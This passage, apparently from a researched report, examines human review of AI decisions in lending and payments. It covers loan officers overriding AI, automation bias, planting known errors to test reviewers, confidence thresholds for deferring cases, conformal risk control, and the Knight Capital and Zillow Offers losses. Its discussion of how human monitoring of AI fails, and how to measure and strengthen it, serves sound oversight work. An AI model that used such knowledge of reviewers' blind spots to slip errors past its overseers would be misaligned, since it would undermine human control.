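| Borrower already had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.5 |
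| Officer asked for documents that the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.5 |
| Approval came on a working day next to a holiday | 5.0% | −0.4 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.2 |

The first five rows concern soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. An officer might learn that a borrower's debt rose to pay for a house renovation that is now finished, or that a borrower's two daughters have few debts and will help with repayments. A model given only the debt figures cannot adjust for these facts. Long comments are harder to interpret, because an officer who has already decided to lend more may write more to justify the decision.

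The next three rows reflect agency problems, which arise when the person deciding has different interests from the firm. Officers may be lenient with people from their home area. They may also approve marginal loans to catch up with colleagues, which this company encouraged by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen. Remote areas matter because officers are supposed to visit and check on the staff who prepare applications there, but the journeys take a long time.

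The car lender had a similar problem. It required an exception and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Dealers choose between competing offers, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to keep a risky loan just below that limit. Underwriters made unusually many loans there. Jansen and colleagues found that, after three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. The machine's advantage in profit was also much larger there, at 7.5 points. A bank that lets staff approve anything up to a fixed amount should look closely at the cases just inside it.

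Chen and colleagues read the next two rows as signs of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. That explanation fits an officer who asks for a bank statement the AI has already analysed. It is less convincing for borrowers with loans elsewhere, because those cases are complicated. Officers may have trusted the AI as much as usual but found it harder to work out the combined effect of several debts. The car lender's underwriters also struggled most with complex cases.

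Fatigue had smaller effects, though the busy hours of 10–11 am and 4–5 pm accounted for a quarter of approvals. Fatigue could matter more in jobs with hundreds of short reviews a day instead of a few half-hour meetings.

Most of these differences depend partly on how one estimates what the AI would have earned. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under any limit that allowed it, all three agency measures remained statistically significant, but only two of the five soft-information measures and one of the four aversion and fatigue measures did. The harm from conflicts of interest is therefore the most secure of these findings.

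Changing how the firm pays its reviewers can improve some of these effects and worsen others. In July 2024 the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of recent loans and half on the number approved. In the following six months, soft information added more value, and shared origins and remote areas did less harm. But pressure from colleagues and officers' apparent resistance to the AI did more harm, and fatigue had a detectable effect for the first time. Officers who know that a default will reduce their pay may work harder and also trust themselves more. Other things changed between the two halves of the year, so the new policy may not explain all of these differences.

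### When reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when the evidence before them should make them doubt it. The officers in Zhejiang had almost the opposite problem, since they routinely reversed the AI's refusals. A firm can have both problems if some staff approve everything and others trust only themselves, and its average override rate might still look sensible.

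A better model can make automation bias worse. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that reviewers have less reason to check carefully as the AI improves, because they rarely find anything wrong. A very accurate AI with an inattentive reviewer may then do worse than a weaker AI with an attentive one. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 CVs, and those who trusted a high-quality AI too much made poorer choices. The study didn't test underwriters, but an underwriter who has approved 400 sound recommendations in a row has the same reason to skim the next one.

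People are selective about following a machine's recommendations. In a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed correct recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones. They tended to be worse at telling the two apart when the AI also predicted how the loan would turn out, though their decisions were about equally good with or without that prediction. These results are preliminary.

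This seems to conflict with Lu's finding that seeing the algorithm's reasons helped. The results may differ because an underwriter can check a reason such as "income fell in March" against a payslip, while a forecast that the borrower will repay in full makes the recommendation sound more certain but gives the underwriter nothing to check.

Reviewers may also prefer not to know the reasons behind an AI's recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. When explanations showed that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided explanations less when these looked purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic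 details.

A bank that relies on reviewers to catch discrimination should therefore show them the explanation without requiring a click, particularly if their pay depends on repayment. But the change in Zhejiang reduced favouritism by linking pay to loan quality. The bank could keep linking pay to repayment and have someone with no stake in repayment check for discrimination.

### Advice that customers are more willing to follow

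People can also add value without making the decision more accurate. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was introducing its customers to investments in personal loans. An AI produced investment advice, and bankers with the final say revised it. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice, but its average quality stayed about the same.

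The researchers then gave customers at the bank's branches money to invest and let them make a first choice. They randomly gave each customer the AI's advice, joint advice from the banker and the AI, or the same joint advice with a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers moved closer to the joint advice than to the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and they earned more as a result.

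Mentioning the AI on the label made no significant difference. It should have mattered if customers had thought that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than a banker alone. A second experiment, conducted online, suggested that people followed the joint advice mainly because they had more emotional trust in a human source.

Yang and colleagues note that a banker's name makes advice more persuasive "for better or worse". The advice in this experiment was good enough that following it paid off, but a banker's name would presumably also make bad advice more persuasive. A bank that keeps bankers for this reason should not count them as a control on the AI's errors, since they did not change the average quality of the advice in this experiment.

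### When a review is worth its cost

The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer can get relevant information that the model lacks. The officers in Zhejiang had half an hour with the applicant, and Costello's suppliers dealt directly with the customers they were assessing. An underwriter who spends 40 seconds on the same figures the model uses has neither advantage, and the car-loan experiment suggests that the model will usually make better use of those figures.

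Checking an AI agent's payment is a different task because it often requires no prediction. The reviewer can compare the payee and amount with the customer's instruction, but a simple program can do the same without getting tired. People are more useful when the instruction is ambiguous or the documents may be false.

The money at stake limits how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's payments are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and a wrong payment loses the full amount. Reviewing a £20,000 payment saves £60 on average, so a £25 review is worthwhile if reviewers rarely stop correct payments, but reviewing a £40 payment saves only 12p on average.

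Conflicts of interest can cancel these gains. Assigning cases at random, as the company in Zhejiang does, helps because reviewers can't choose their friends' applications. It also helps to reassign a case if the reviewer knows the applicant. Reviewers also need to know that a well-founded override won't count against them when the manager compares how many cases each reviewer has finished.

### Measuring what reviewers contribute

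A high agreement rate, like the one in the opening example, doesn't show whether reviewers are still checking.

Recording what reviewers think before they see the AI's recommendation helps, at least in a random sample of cases. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial that was due to run until 30 September 2026, is designed to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the officer's final action. With these three records, a bank can find cases in which an officer dropped a correct judgement to follow the AI and cases in which the AI corrected the officer's mistake. Officers who form a view first may also pay more attention, though each review will take longer.

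The trial gives the AI assistant to officers whose staff number ends in an odd digit, so it can show whether officers do better with the assistant than without it. A bank that wants to know whether it needs the officers has to compare officers using AI with AI alone.

A lender can measure what reviewers add directly by randomly assigning some cases to the model alone and others to the model with a reviewer, then comparing the total cost of errors once the outcomes are known. The two groups will receive the same decision in most cases, so the difference between them will be small and hard to detect. If review cuts the default rate from 5% to 4.5%, the lender needs about 28,000 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

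A lender can learn more from fewer loans by randomising only the cases where the model and the underwriters disagree. Suppose underwriters want to refuse 400 loans that the model would approve, and the lender lets a random 200 go ahead. If 30 of those borrowers default, the rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 21%. Refusing such loans saves money if the default rate is above 10%, so the underwriters' objections were probably worthwhile, though this evidence only just supports that conclusion. Making the 200 loans would have cost the lender £100,000 compared with refusing them. The test also lets the model override a person's objection, so a lender can't use it where the law or its own rules give the person the final say.

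Planting known errors is cheaper and gives results within weeks. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A bank can test its reviewers by adding cases with clearly wrong recommendations, such as approving a loan based on someone else's payslip or a payment whose account number differs from the invoice by one digit. The system must block the planted cases before any money moves. Loans that later defaulted make poor test cases, because a sensible underwriter might have approved many of them on the evidence available at the time.

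If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for similar errors is probably between 55% and 82%. The bank should also include unusual cases where the recommendation is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything odd would catch every planted error but also turn away many good customers.

Planted errors can easily make reviewers look better than they are. If one case in 20 contains a planted error and only one in 200 contains a real one, reviewers will find errors often enough to stay alert, and their attention may fade when the test ends. Planting a few cases throughout the year measures their performance more fairly, especially if some arrive in the last hour of the day or before a holiday. Even then, the catch rate covers only the kinds of mistakes that someone at the bank has thought of. To look for others, the bank can have a second person investigate a random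 sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, without knowing what the model or the first reviewer decided.

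## Automating some cases and passing on the rest

In the earlier payment example, a £25 review saved £60 on a £20,000 payment but only 12p on a £40 one. The bank can therefore have people check the large payments and let the agent make the small ones alone. Similarly, a lender can let its model approve applicants who are almost certain to repay and send the doubtful ones to underwriters. Both firms need a rule for deferral, which means passing a case from the model to a human reviewer.

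### When to defer a case

A firm should defer a case when

expected loss if the model decides > expected loss if a reviewer decides + cost of the review.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, turns this into a confidence bar. The paper is a proposal for systems that read invoices and bank statements, and it reports no measurements. Suppose the model has a probability q of being right, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the result is still wrong after review with probability r. The expected loss is (1 − q) × L if the model acts alone and c + r × L if a person reviews the case. Review is cheaper when

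c + r × L < (1 − q) × L.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L.

The right-hand side is the confidence bar, and the firm defers any case in which q is below it. The table shows the bar when a review costs £25 and leaves a 1% chance of error.

| Loss from an error | Defer if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| £40 | 36.5% |
| £500 | 94.0% |
| £20,000 | 98.9% |

A £40 payment goes to a reviewer only if the model is probably wrong, and for losses below about £25, review never pays.

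C. K. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970, for classifiers that can decline to answer. It is the special case in which reviewers never make mistakes and every case has the same review cost, c, and the same loss from an error, L. The bar is then always 1 − c/L. A bank that assumed a review cost of £25 and a loss of £500 would set the bar at 95%. It would review a £40 payment at 90% confidence, spending £25 to avoid an expected loss of £4. It would also release a £20,000 payment at 97% confidence, with an expected loss of £600, although reviewing it would have cut the expected total cost, including the review, to £225.

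For loans, the assumption that reviewers never make mistakes is the bigger problem. At the earlier costs of £9,000 for a false approval and £1,000 for a false refusal, an infallible £25 review would be worthwhile at any predicted risk from about 0.3% to 97.5%, which covers nearly every applicant. But no underwriter can tell from an application who will lose their job next year. If underwriters can avoid only 5% of the model's expected loss, a review is worth its £25 cost only where that loss exceeds £500, which means at predicted risks between about 5.6% and 50%. The lender would let the model approve applicants below that range and refuse those above it.

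### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 cases, of which the model would get 500 wrong.

| Confidence bar | Coverage | Errors the model makes alone | Selective risk | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | 170 | 2.0% | 1,500 |
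| 95% | 75% | 95 | 1.3% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 50% | 20 | 0.4% | 5,000 |

Each time the firm raises the bar, further errors cost more to catch. Raising it from 90% to 95% sends reviewers another 1,000 cases, of which 75 are errors. If each review costs £25 and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, each error caught costs about £560. Raising the bar from 95% to 99% sends them 2,500 more cases, again with 75 errors, so each one caught costs about £1,400. If an error costs the firm £1,000, the 95% bar is the best of the four, assuming reviewers rarely change correct decisions to wrong ones.

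Lonkar notes that raising the bar can increase selective risk, though it can't increase coverage. Suppose all 95 errors left at the 95% bar came from one fraud ring whose payments the model scored above 99%. Raising the bar to 99% would remove 2,500 correct decisions and no errors, so selective risk would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%. A firm therefore has to measure the trade-off on its own cases.

The firm also has to fit the bar to its staff. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum error rate and the number of cases reviewers can handle, then choosing the cheapest bar that meets both limits. With a 1% limit on selective risk and staff for 3,000 reviews, no bar in the table meets both. The system then isn't ready to act alone, and Lonkar rules out relaxing the limit after seeing the test results. The firm can still hire more reviewers or improve the model.

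### Agents with equal accuracy and different review bills

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review, because one may assign low confidence to most of its errors while the other assigns the same confidence to every case.

*READY or Not*, a September 2026 study from Scale AI, measured this on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to work out from hospital records whether a patient had suffered a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer. The researchers used half the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, then tested it unchanged on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower confidence bound on the share of correct final answers reached the target.

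GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. For a firm with 10,000 cases a month, the difference would be 960 reviews, or £24,000 a month at £25 per review. Some agents also stated too few levels of confidence to allow much choice in setting the threshold for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels across all its answers.

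The researchers assumed a 90% success rate for reviewers rather than measuring it, so no agent could meet a target above 90%. They suggest reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still pass. A bank could then check that its own reviewers exceed that rate. The review rates don't apply to finance, because the audits were medical and a bank would want far more than 76% of its payments to be right.

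The method also depends on when review happens. The researchers could test many bars on the same saved answers because review came after the agent had finished. If a person approves each payment while an agent is still working, a refusal changes what the agent does next, so the bank has to run the agent again for each rule it wants to test.

### Predicting when the reviewer will be wrong

With a confidence threshold, the model passes a case to a human reviewer when its confidence is low, but the reviewer may be even more likely to get that case wrong. A method called learning to defer addresses this by also predicting whether the reviewer would get the case right.

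*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, called DeCCaF, for teams of fraud analysts. One model, a classifier, estimates the probability that an application for a bank account is fraudulent. Another estimates the probability that each analyst would judge that application correctly. This second model can be trained on records that contain only one analyst's decision per case, as a bank's records normally do. Both models give more weight in training to cases where a mistake would cost more. A solver then divides each batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier. It looks for the best overall result while limiting each analyst's workload, because the best analyst might otherwise get every case.

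Some other methods train the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this because a bank may be short of analysts one day and need the classifier to decide cases it never learned to handle.

The tests of DeCCaF used synthetic applications modelled on real ones and teams of nine simulated analysts. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier and each analyst decided about a tenth of them. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 flagged applications. A missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong refusal costs 0.057, so a missed fraud is about 18 times as costly.

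| Who decides the flagged applications | Alert model flags 5% of honest applicants | Alert model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (refuse them all) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, by a rival deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, by DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios with different cost ratios and alert rates. They don't say which baseline this figure uses, but it is probably the rival deferral method, since DeCCaF's costs averaged about 9% lower than that method's. DeCCaF's costs were also about 13% lower than with random assignment and 25% lower than with the classifier alone. In one scenario, the difference between DeCCaF and random assignment was not statistically significant.

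The 25% figure makes the analysts look better than it should, because the costs exclude their pay and people decided nine-tenths of the flagged cases. A bank that wants to automate the decisions on most of its alerts would need a different test.

The analysts' errors also came from a formula, which reversed the true answer with a probability that depended on the application and the alert model's score. The researchers set the formula so that each analyst would do better than a policy of refusing every flagged application. The test shows that DeCCaF can exploit predictable patterns in people's errors, but not that real analysts have such patterns. Simulated analysts also can't phone an applicant, get tired, or become more suspicious once they realise they see only flagged cases.

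Even with simulated analysts, predicting their errors doesn't always help. FiFAR, the earlier dataset from Alves and colleagues, has 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. In the main tests, a simple rule refused the highest-scoring applications, gave the next highest to analysts at random and accepted the rest. Its error costs ranged from 746 to 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. Two methods that predicted each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. The better of these two methods did best when every analyst on the team had simpler habits, such as a strong bias against older applicants. Before adopting learning to defer, a bank should check that the method beats a simple confidence threshold on its own analysts' decisions.

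### What conformal risk control guarantees

The bars so far depend on the model's confidence being well calibrated. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, sets a bar that limits expected errors even if it isn't. For selective automation, the steps are:

1. Take n past cases with known outcomes that nobody used to train the model.
2. For each possible bar, count the cases that the model would have decided alone and got wrong. Call this number k.
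3. Calculate (k + 1) / (n + 1). The added 1 allows for the next case being an error.
4. Use the lowest bar at which the result is within the chosen limit.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the bank uses the 10,000 cases in the coverage table. The 90% bar gives 171 / 10,001, or 1.7%, which is too high. The 95% bar gives 96 / 10,001, or 0.96%, so the bank can use it.

The guarantee is that there is at most a 1% chance that the model will decide the next case alone and get it wrong. The 1% is a share of all cases, including those that people review. Selective risk, the error rate among only the cases the model decides alone, is 1.3% at the same bar. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the bank might have drawn, so a bank with an unlucky sample can have a true rate above 1%. Deng's audit procedure for fraud decisions gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance of authorising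 an action whose risk is too high.

The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then like a random draw from a pile of 10,001, and its chance of being an error can't exceed the share of errors in the pile. A payment from a new type of scam breaks this assumption, so if the model is confident about such payments, its error rate can rise to any level while the calculation still gives 0.96%. More old cases won't fix this. Some versions of the method adjust the bar as new outcomes arrive, which could work for card fraud, but a lender would wait years for the outcomes of three-year loans.

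### Rare cases and the break-even price of a review

A guarantee about all cases together can hide complete failure on the rare ones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, a July 2026 benchmark by Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, measured this on 15 public datasets, including credit default and card fraud. The benchmark mainly covers conformal prediction, a simpler relative of conformal risk control. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible answers, such as "will repay", "will default", both or neither. The model acts when the set contains exactly one answer, and a person takes the rest.

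The researchers aimed for sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time. They also call this share coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of cases the firm automates. When they calibrated on all cases together, the sets contained the true answer for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. Common cases dominate the overall figure, as they do with accuracy. The card data, for example, have about 580 legitimate payments for every fraud. Calibrating the rare and common cases separately raised the figure for rare cases to 92.2%. Among Taiwanese credit card customers who defaulted, it rose from 57.7% to 90.3%.

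This protection requires much more human review. The share of cases sent to people rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, and it was 71.9% in a version designed to reduce costs.

To find out whether that is worth paying for, Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even price for each review:

(cost of errors with an ordinary threshold − cost of the model's remaining errors) / share of cases deferred.

Deferring a case for review saves money if the review costs less than the break-even price. When a false alarm costs 1, the reported break-even price rises from 0.82 if a missed case costs 5 to 4.35 if it costs 50.

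These figures are rough. For a missed case costing 10, the paper gives two average costs per case for the ordinary threshold, 0.340 and 0.510. With separate calibration, the model's remaining errors cost 0.143, apparently excluding the price of review. The break-even price per review is then about 0.51 using the first figure and 0.96 using the second, so a bank paying 0.75 would lose money in the first calculation and save money in the second. A firm should put its own error rates into the formula.

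Singh and colleagues measured the models' errors but not those of human reviewers. Their main calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, and they estimate that the savings disappear once reviewers are wrong about 18% of the time. A fraud investigator might be wrong less often than that, because a payment is already either fraudulent or legitimate when it is reviewed. Nobody reviewing a credit application can know whether the customer will default, so the 13.6% saving reported for the Taiwanese data is probably too high.

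### Errors that never reach a reviewer

The model produces both the decision and the confidence score, so whatever causes a wrong decision may also cause a high score. In the coverage table, 20 errors remain even at the 99% threshold, and fraudsters have an incentive to look for payments that produce such errors. Random audits of automated decisions will find some of them.

Checks that don't use the model's confidence can find other errors. Lonkar gives the example of a bank statement that shows a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees in brackets, meaning the money left the account. If the system drops the brackets and reads the payment as a deposit, the running balance will be out by 960,000 rupees, and checking the arithmetic will reveal the error however confident the system was. This check wouldn't catch a wrong account number.

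The system's confidence must also apply to the whole decision. A system can be 99% sure of each word on an invoice and still match the tax to the wrong invoice. Lonkar therefore proposes separate error limits for amounts, signs, account identifiers and other critical facts, so that thousands of correct descriptions can't make up for wrong payees. When the system defers a document, the reviewer would see where on the page each value came from and any check that failed. The firm would record whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct value or left the case unresolved.

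### Queues that overflow

Suppose a bank's model handles 1,000 applications an hour and defers 5% of them to analysts. Five analysts who can each review 12 an hour can handle 60, so they can keep up with the 50 that arrive, though short queues will form because cases arrive in bursts. If a new scam raises deferrals to 8%, 80 cases arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 20. After eight hours, 160 applicants are waiting, which is more than two and a half hours of work for the whole team.

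Singh and colleagues suggest allowing a higher error rate when reviewers are overloaded, so that the model defers fewer cases. This shortens the queue but relaxes the error limit when cases least resemble those the bank tested. Lonkar's approach would keep the limit and leave people waiting. Most banks would do better to hold the excess cases if customers can wait, and to stop taking new ones automatically if they can't. Either way, someone has to decide beforehand what happens to a case that no reviewer reaches in time, because the software will otherwise apply whatever default its developers chose.

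### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Firms often measure reviewers on ordinary cases and then send them difficult ones. Suppose a bank finds that 1% of decisions are still wrong after review and, for errors that cost £500, sets the bar at 94%. If reviewers get 15% of the deferred cases wrong, the right bar is 80%. Between those two levels, review would cost the bank more than it saves, and above 85% the reviewers would make more errors than the model. The car-loan experiment suggests that this can happen, since its underwriters did worst against the machine on complicated applications. A firm should therefore measure its reviewers on the cases they will receive, and measure them again if it moves the bar.

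Deferral can also distort how managers judge staff. If DeCCaF assigns the hardest applications to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate goes up. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data for retraining the system. Regularly seeing ordinary cases may also help reviewers remember what an honest application looks like.

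### Customers who wait longer

A model is often less confident about people who are rare in its training data. Suppose a lender defers 5% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of recent immigrants. Both groups could have the same approval and error rates, yet the immigrants would far more often have to wait days and send in extra documents. Comparing error rates won't reveal this, so the lender also has to compare deferral rates and waiting times by group.

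Human review does not necessarily make the final decisions fairer, either. In FiFAR's main tests, the model alone wrongly refused one age group about three times as often as the other. When the simple confidence rule passed cases to analysts, the ratio rose slightly, to about 3.4. Alves and colleagues had designed some of the analysts to be as biased as the model and others to be more biased, so this result is weak evidence about real teams. But it shows that deferral can pass a group's cases from a biased model to equally biased people.

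### Routing by amount or reversibility

A bank can send every payment above, say, £10,000 to a person, whatever the model's confidence. The bank knows the amount exactly, while confidence is only an estimate, so this rule catches large errors even when the model's confidence is high. Managers can also predict the workload from past payments.

The rule wastes reviewers' time on safe payments, such as a company's monthly rent to the same landlord, and lets through every error below the limit. A fraudster can split £30,000 into four payments of £7,500, so the limit should apply to the total paid to each payee over a period. An agent can also misread an invoice for £12,500 as one for £1,250 and underpay the supplier without triggering a review.

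Reversibility matters because L in the deferral rule is the money the bank can't get back. If the bank expects to recover 95% of a mistaken £20,000 transfer to another of its own customers, an error costs £1,000 and the threshold falls from 98.9% to 96.5%. An instant transfer of the same size to another bank might require the full 98.9%. The loss also depends on how the firm will use the output. As Lonkar notes, a misread date may do little harm in a search index but a lot of harm if it sets a filing deadline.

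None of these studies directly compares routing by amount with routing by confidence. The BBVA fraud test suggests a bank should use both, because taking payment amounts into account made the missed frauds much less costly. But that method still relies on the model's score, and a large enough error in the score can let any payment through. A bank should therefore require a person's approval for payments that are both large and hard to recover, whatever the model's confidence. For all other payments, the confidence required for the model to act alone should rise with the possible loss.

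## Risks that an average error rate hides

Deferral rules are applied to each case separately, so they can't be used to distinguish a model whose errors are scattered from one whose errors occur together. Both models may have the same average error rate.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year and compares two models that each wrongly approve 1% of loans in the long run. Model A makes 100 false approvals a year, give or take 20. Model B makes none in nine years out of ten and 1,000 in the other year, when a recession or a faulty data feed causes it to fail. At £9,000 per false approval, both cost an average of £900,000 a year. The lender can plan for A's losses and cover them from its margins. B's bad year costs £9 million, enough to wipe out the earlier example's lender, which had £8 million of capital.

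A one-year trial would probably favour B. B has a 90% chance of making no errors in 10,000 loans, and the rule of three would then put its error rate below 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the true long-run rate. But these loans all depend on the same conditions, so for this purpose they amount to one observation of a good year. B is also harder to supervise, because its reviewers would find no errors for years and then face a portfolio in which one loan in ten is wrong.

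Whether a person approving each case could stop such a cluster depends on what causes it.

### A software fault at trading speed

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the cause in detail in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

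The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

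When trading opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

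Knight checked orders before they reached the router but didn't check them adequately afterwards. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in under a second. Staff monitored positions on a system that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures for handling a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

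A person approving each customer order would have seen 212 ordinary orders and let them through, and nobody could have approved the router's own orders at 1,500 a second. Staff had time to act before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

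After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight's technology staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight's past routing record would not have revealed the danger. The router normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so it had routed an enormous number of orders correctly, but none of them had combined the old code with the reused flag. A better warning came in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. An average error rate would have counted that as one bad morning among hundreds of good ones. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether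 its other systems could send wrong orders.

The Knight case shows how much damage a small fault can do when a system acts faster than people can follow and no automatic limit stops it. Knight's router was conventional trading software that followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. But a small fault in an AI agent with the same access to the market could do as much damage. An agent might also be harder to repair under pressure, since Knight's engineers had readable code to search and still made the problem worse.

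### Offers that the wrong sellers accept

A model can also lose money without malfunctioning if customers choose which of its decisions take effect. Suppose a company uses a model to make instant cash offers for 300 homes, each worth $400,000. The model values a third of them 10% too low, a third correctly and a third 10% too high, so its average error is zero. The company offers 4% less than each valuation. The owners know their homes well, so they mostly accept when the offer is generous.

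| Model's valuation | Offer | Owners who accept | Gain or loss per home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | $345,600 | 5 of 100 | +$54,400 | +$272,000 |
| $400,000 | $384,000 | 40 of 100 | +$16,000 | +$640,000 |
| $440,000 | $422,400 | 90 of 100 | −$22,400 | −$2,016,000 |

The company buys 135 homes and loses about $8,200 on each, before any selling costs. If every owner had accepted its offer, it would have gained $16,000 per home. The model overvalued those 135 homes by about $25,000 on average, even though its average error across all 300 homes was zero.

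Economists call this adverse selection, in which the better-informed side deals mainly when the terms are wrong in its favour. Lower offers would reduce the loss on each overvalued home but drive away owners who had received fair offers. Greater accuracy would help more. If errors were 5% instead of 10%, and 15, 40 and 75 owners accepted, the company would gain about $7,100 per home.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studied iBuyers, American companies that use algorithms to price and buy homes. They paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes and resold at a gross profit of about 5%. The homes' recorded features, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in the iBuyers' prices, but only 68% in other sales. Other buyers were presumably also paying for things that are hard to record in a database, such as the view or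 the state of the house next door.

The iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. Both findings fit adverse selection. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract sellers with problem properties.

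Lenders face the same problem when borrowers compare offers. A borrower will often take the cheapest loan, which may come from the lender that underestimated the risk most. A test on all past applicants won't reveal this, so the lender also has to measure the model's errors among the people who accept its offers.

### Why Zillow Offers closed

Zillow, an American property website, ran one of these businesses, called Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October it stopped signing contracts to buy more homes that year, citing limits on its capacity to renovate and process them. On 2 November its board decided to close the business.

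In the closing announcement, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price at which Zillow sold homes that year. The iBuyers in Buchak and colleagues' data earned a gross profit of about 5%, so an error of that size would turn that profit into a loss.

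Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, reports write-downs of $407.9 million for the whole year and a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the segment that contained Zillow Offers. Accounts of the closure often quote the larger figure, but wrong prices caused only part of that loss, which also includes costs such as staff, interest and $71 million for impairment and restructuring.

The company gave several explanations. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". In its annual report, the company also cited capacity constraints and other operational problems, made worse by the pandemic, labour shortages and an unprecedented housing market. It told shareholders in a letter that the business would also need too much capital to reach a profitable size, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of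 forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

The filings therefore show that Zillow paid more for its homes than it later expected to get, and that its managers no longer trusted their ability to forecast prices. They leave the cause of the valuation errors uncertain, and a company has some reason to blame an unpredictable market instead of its own judgement.

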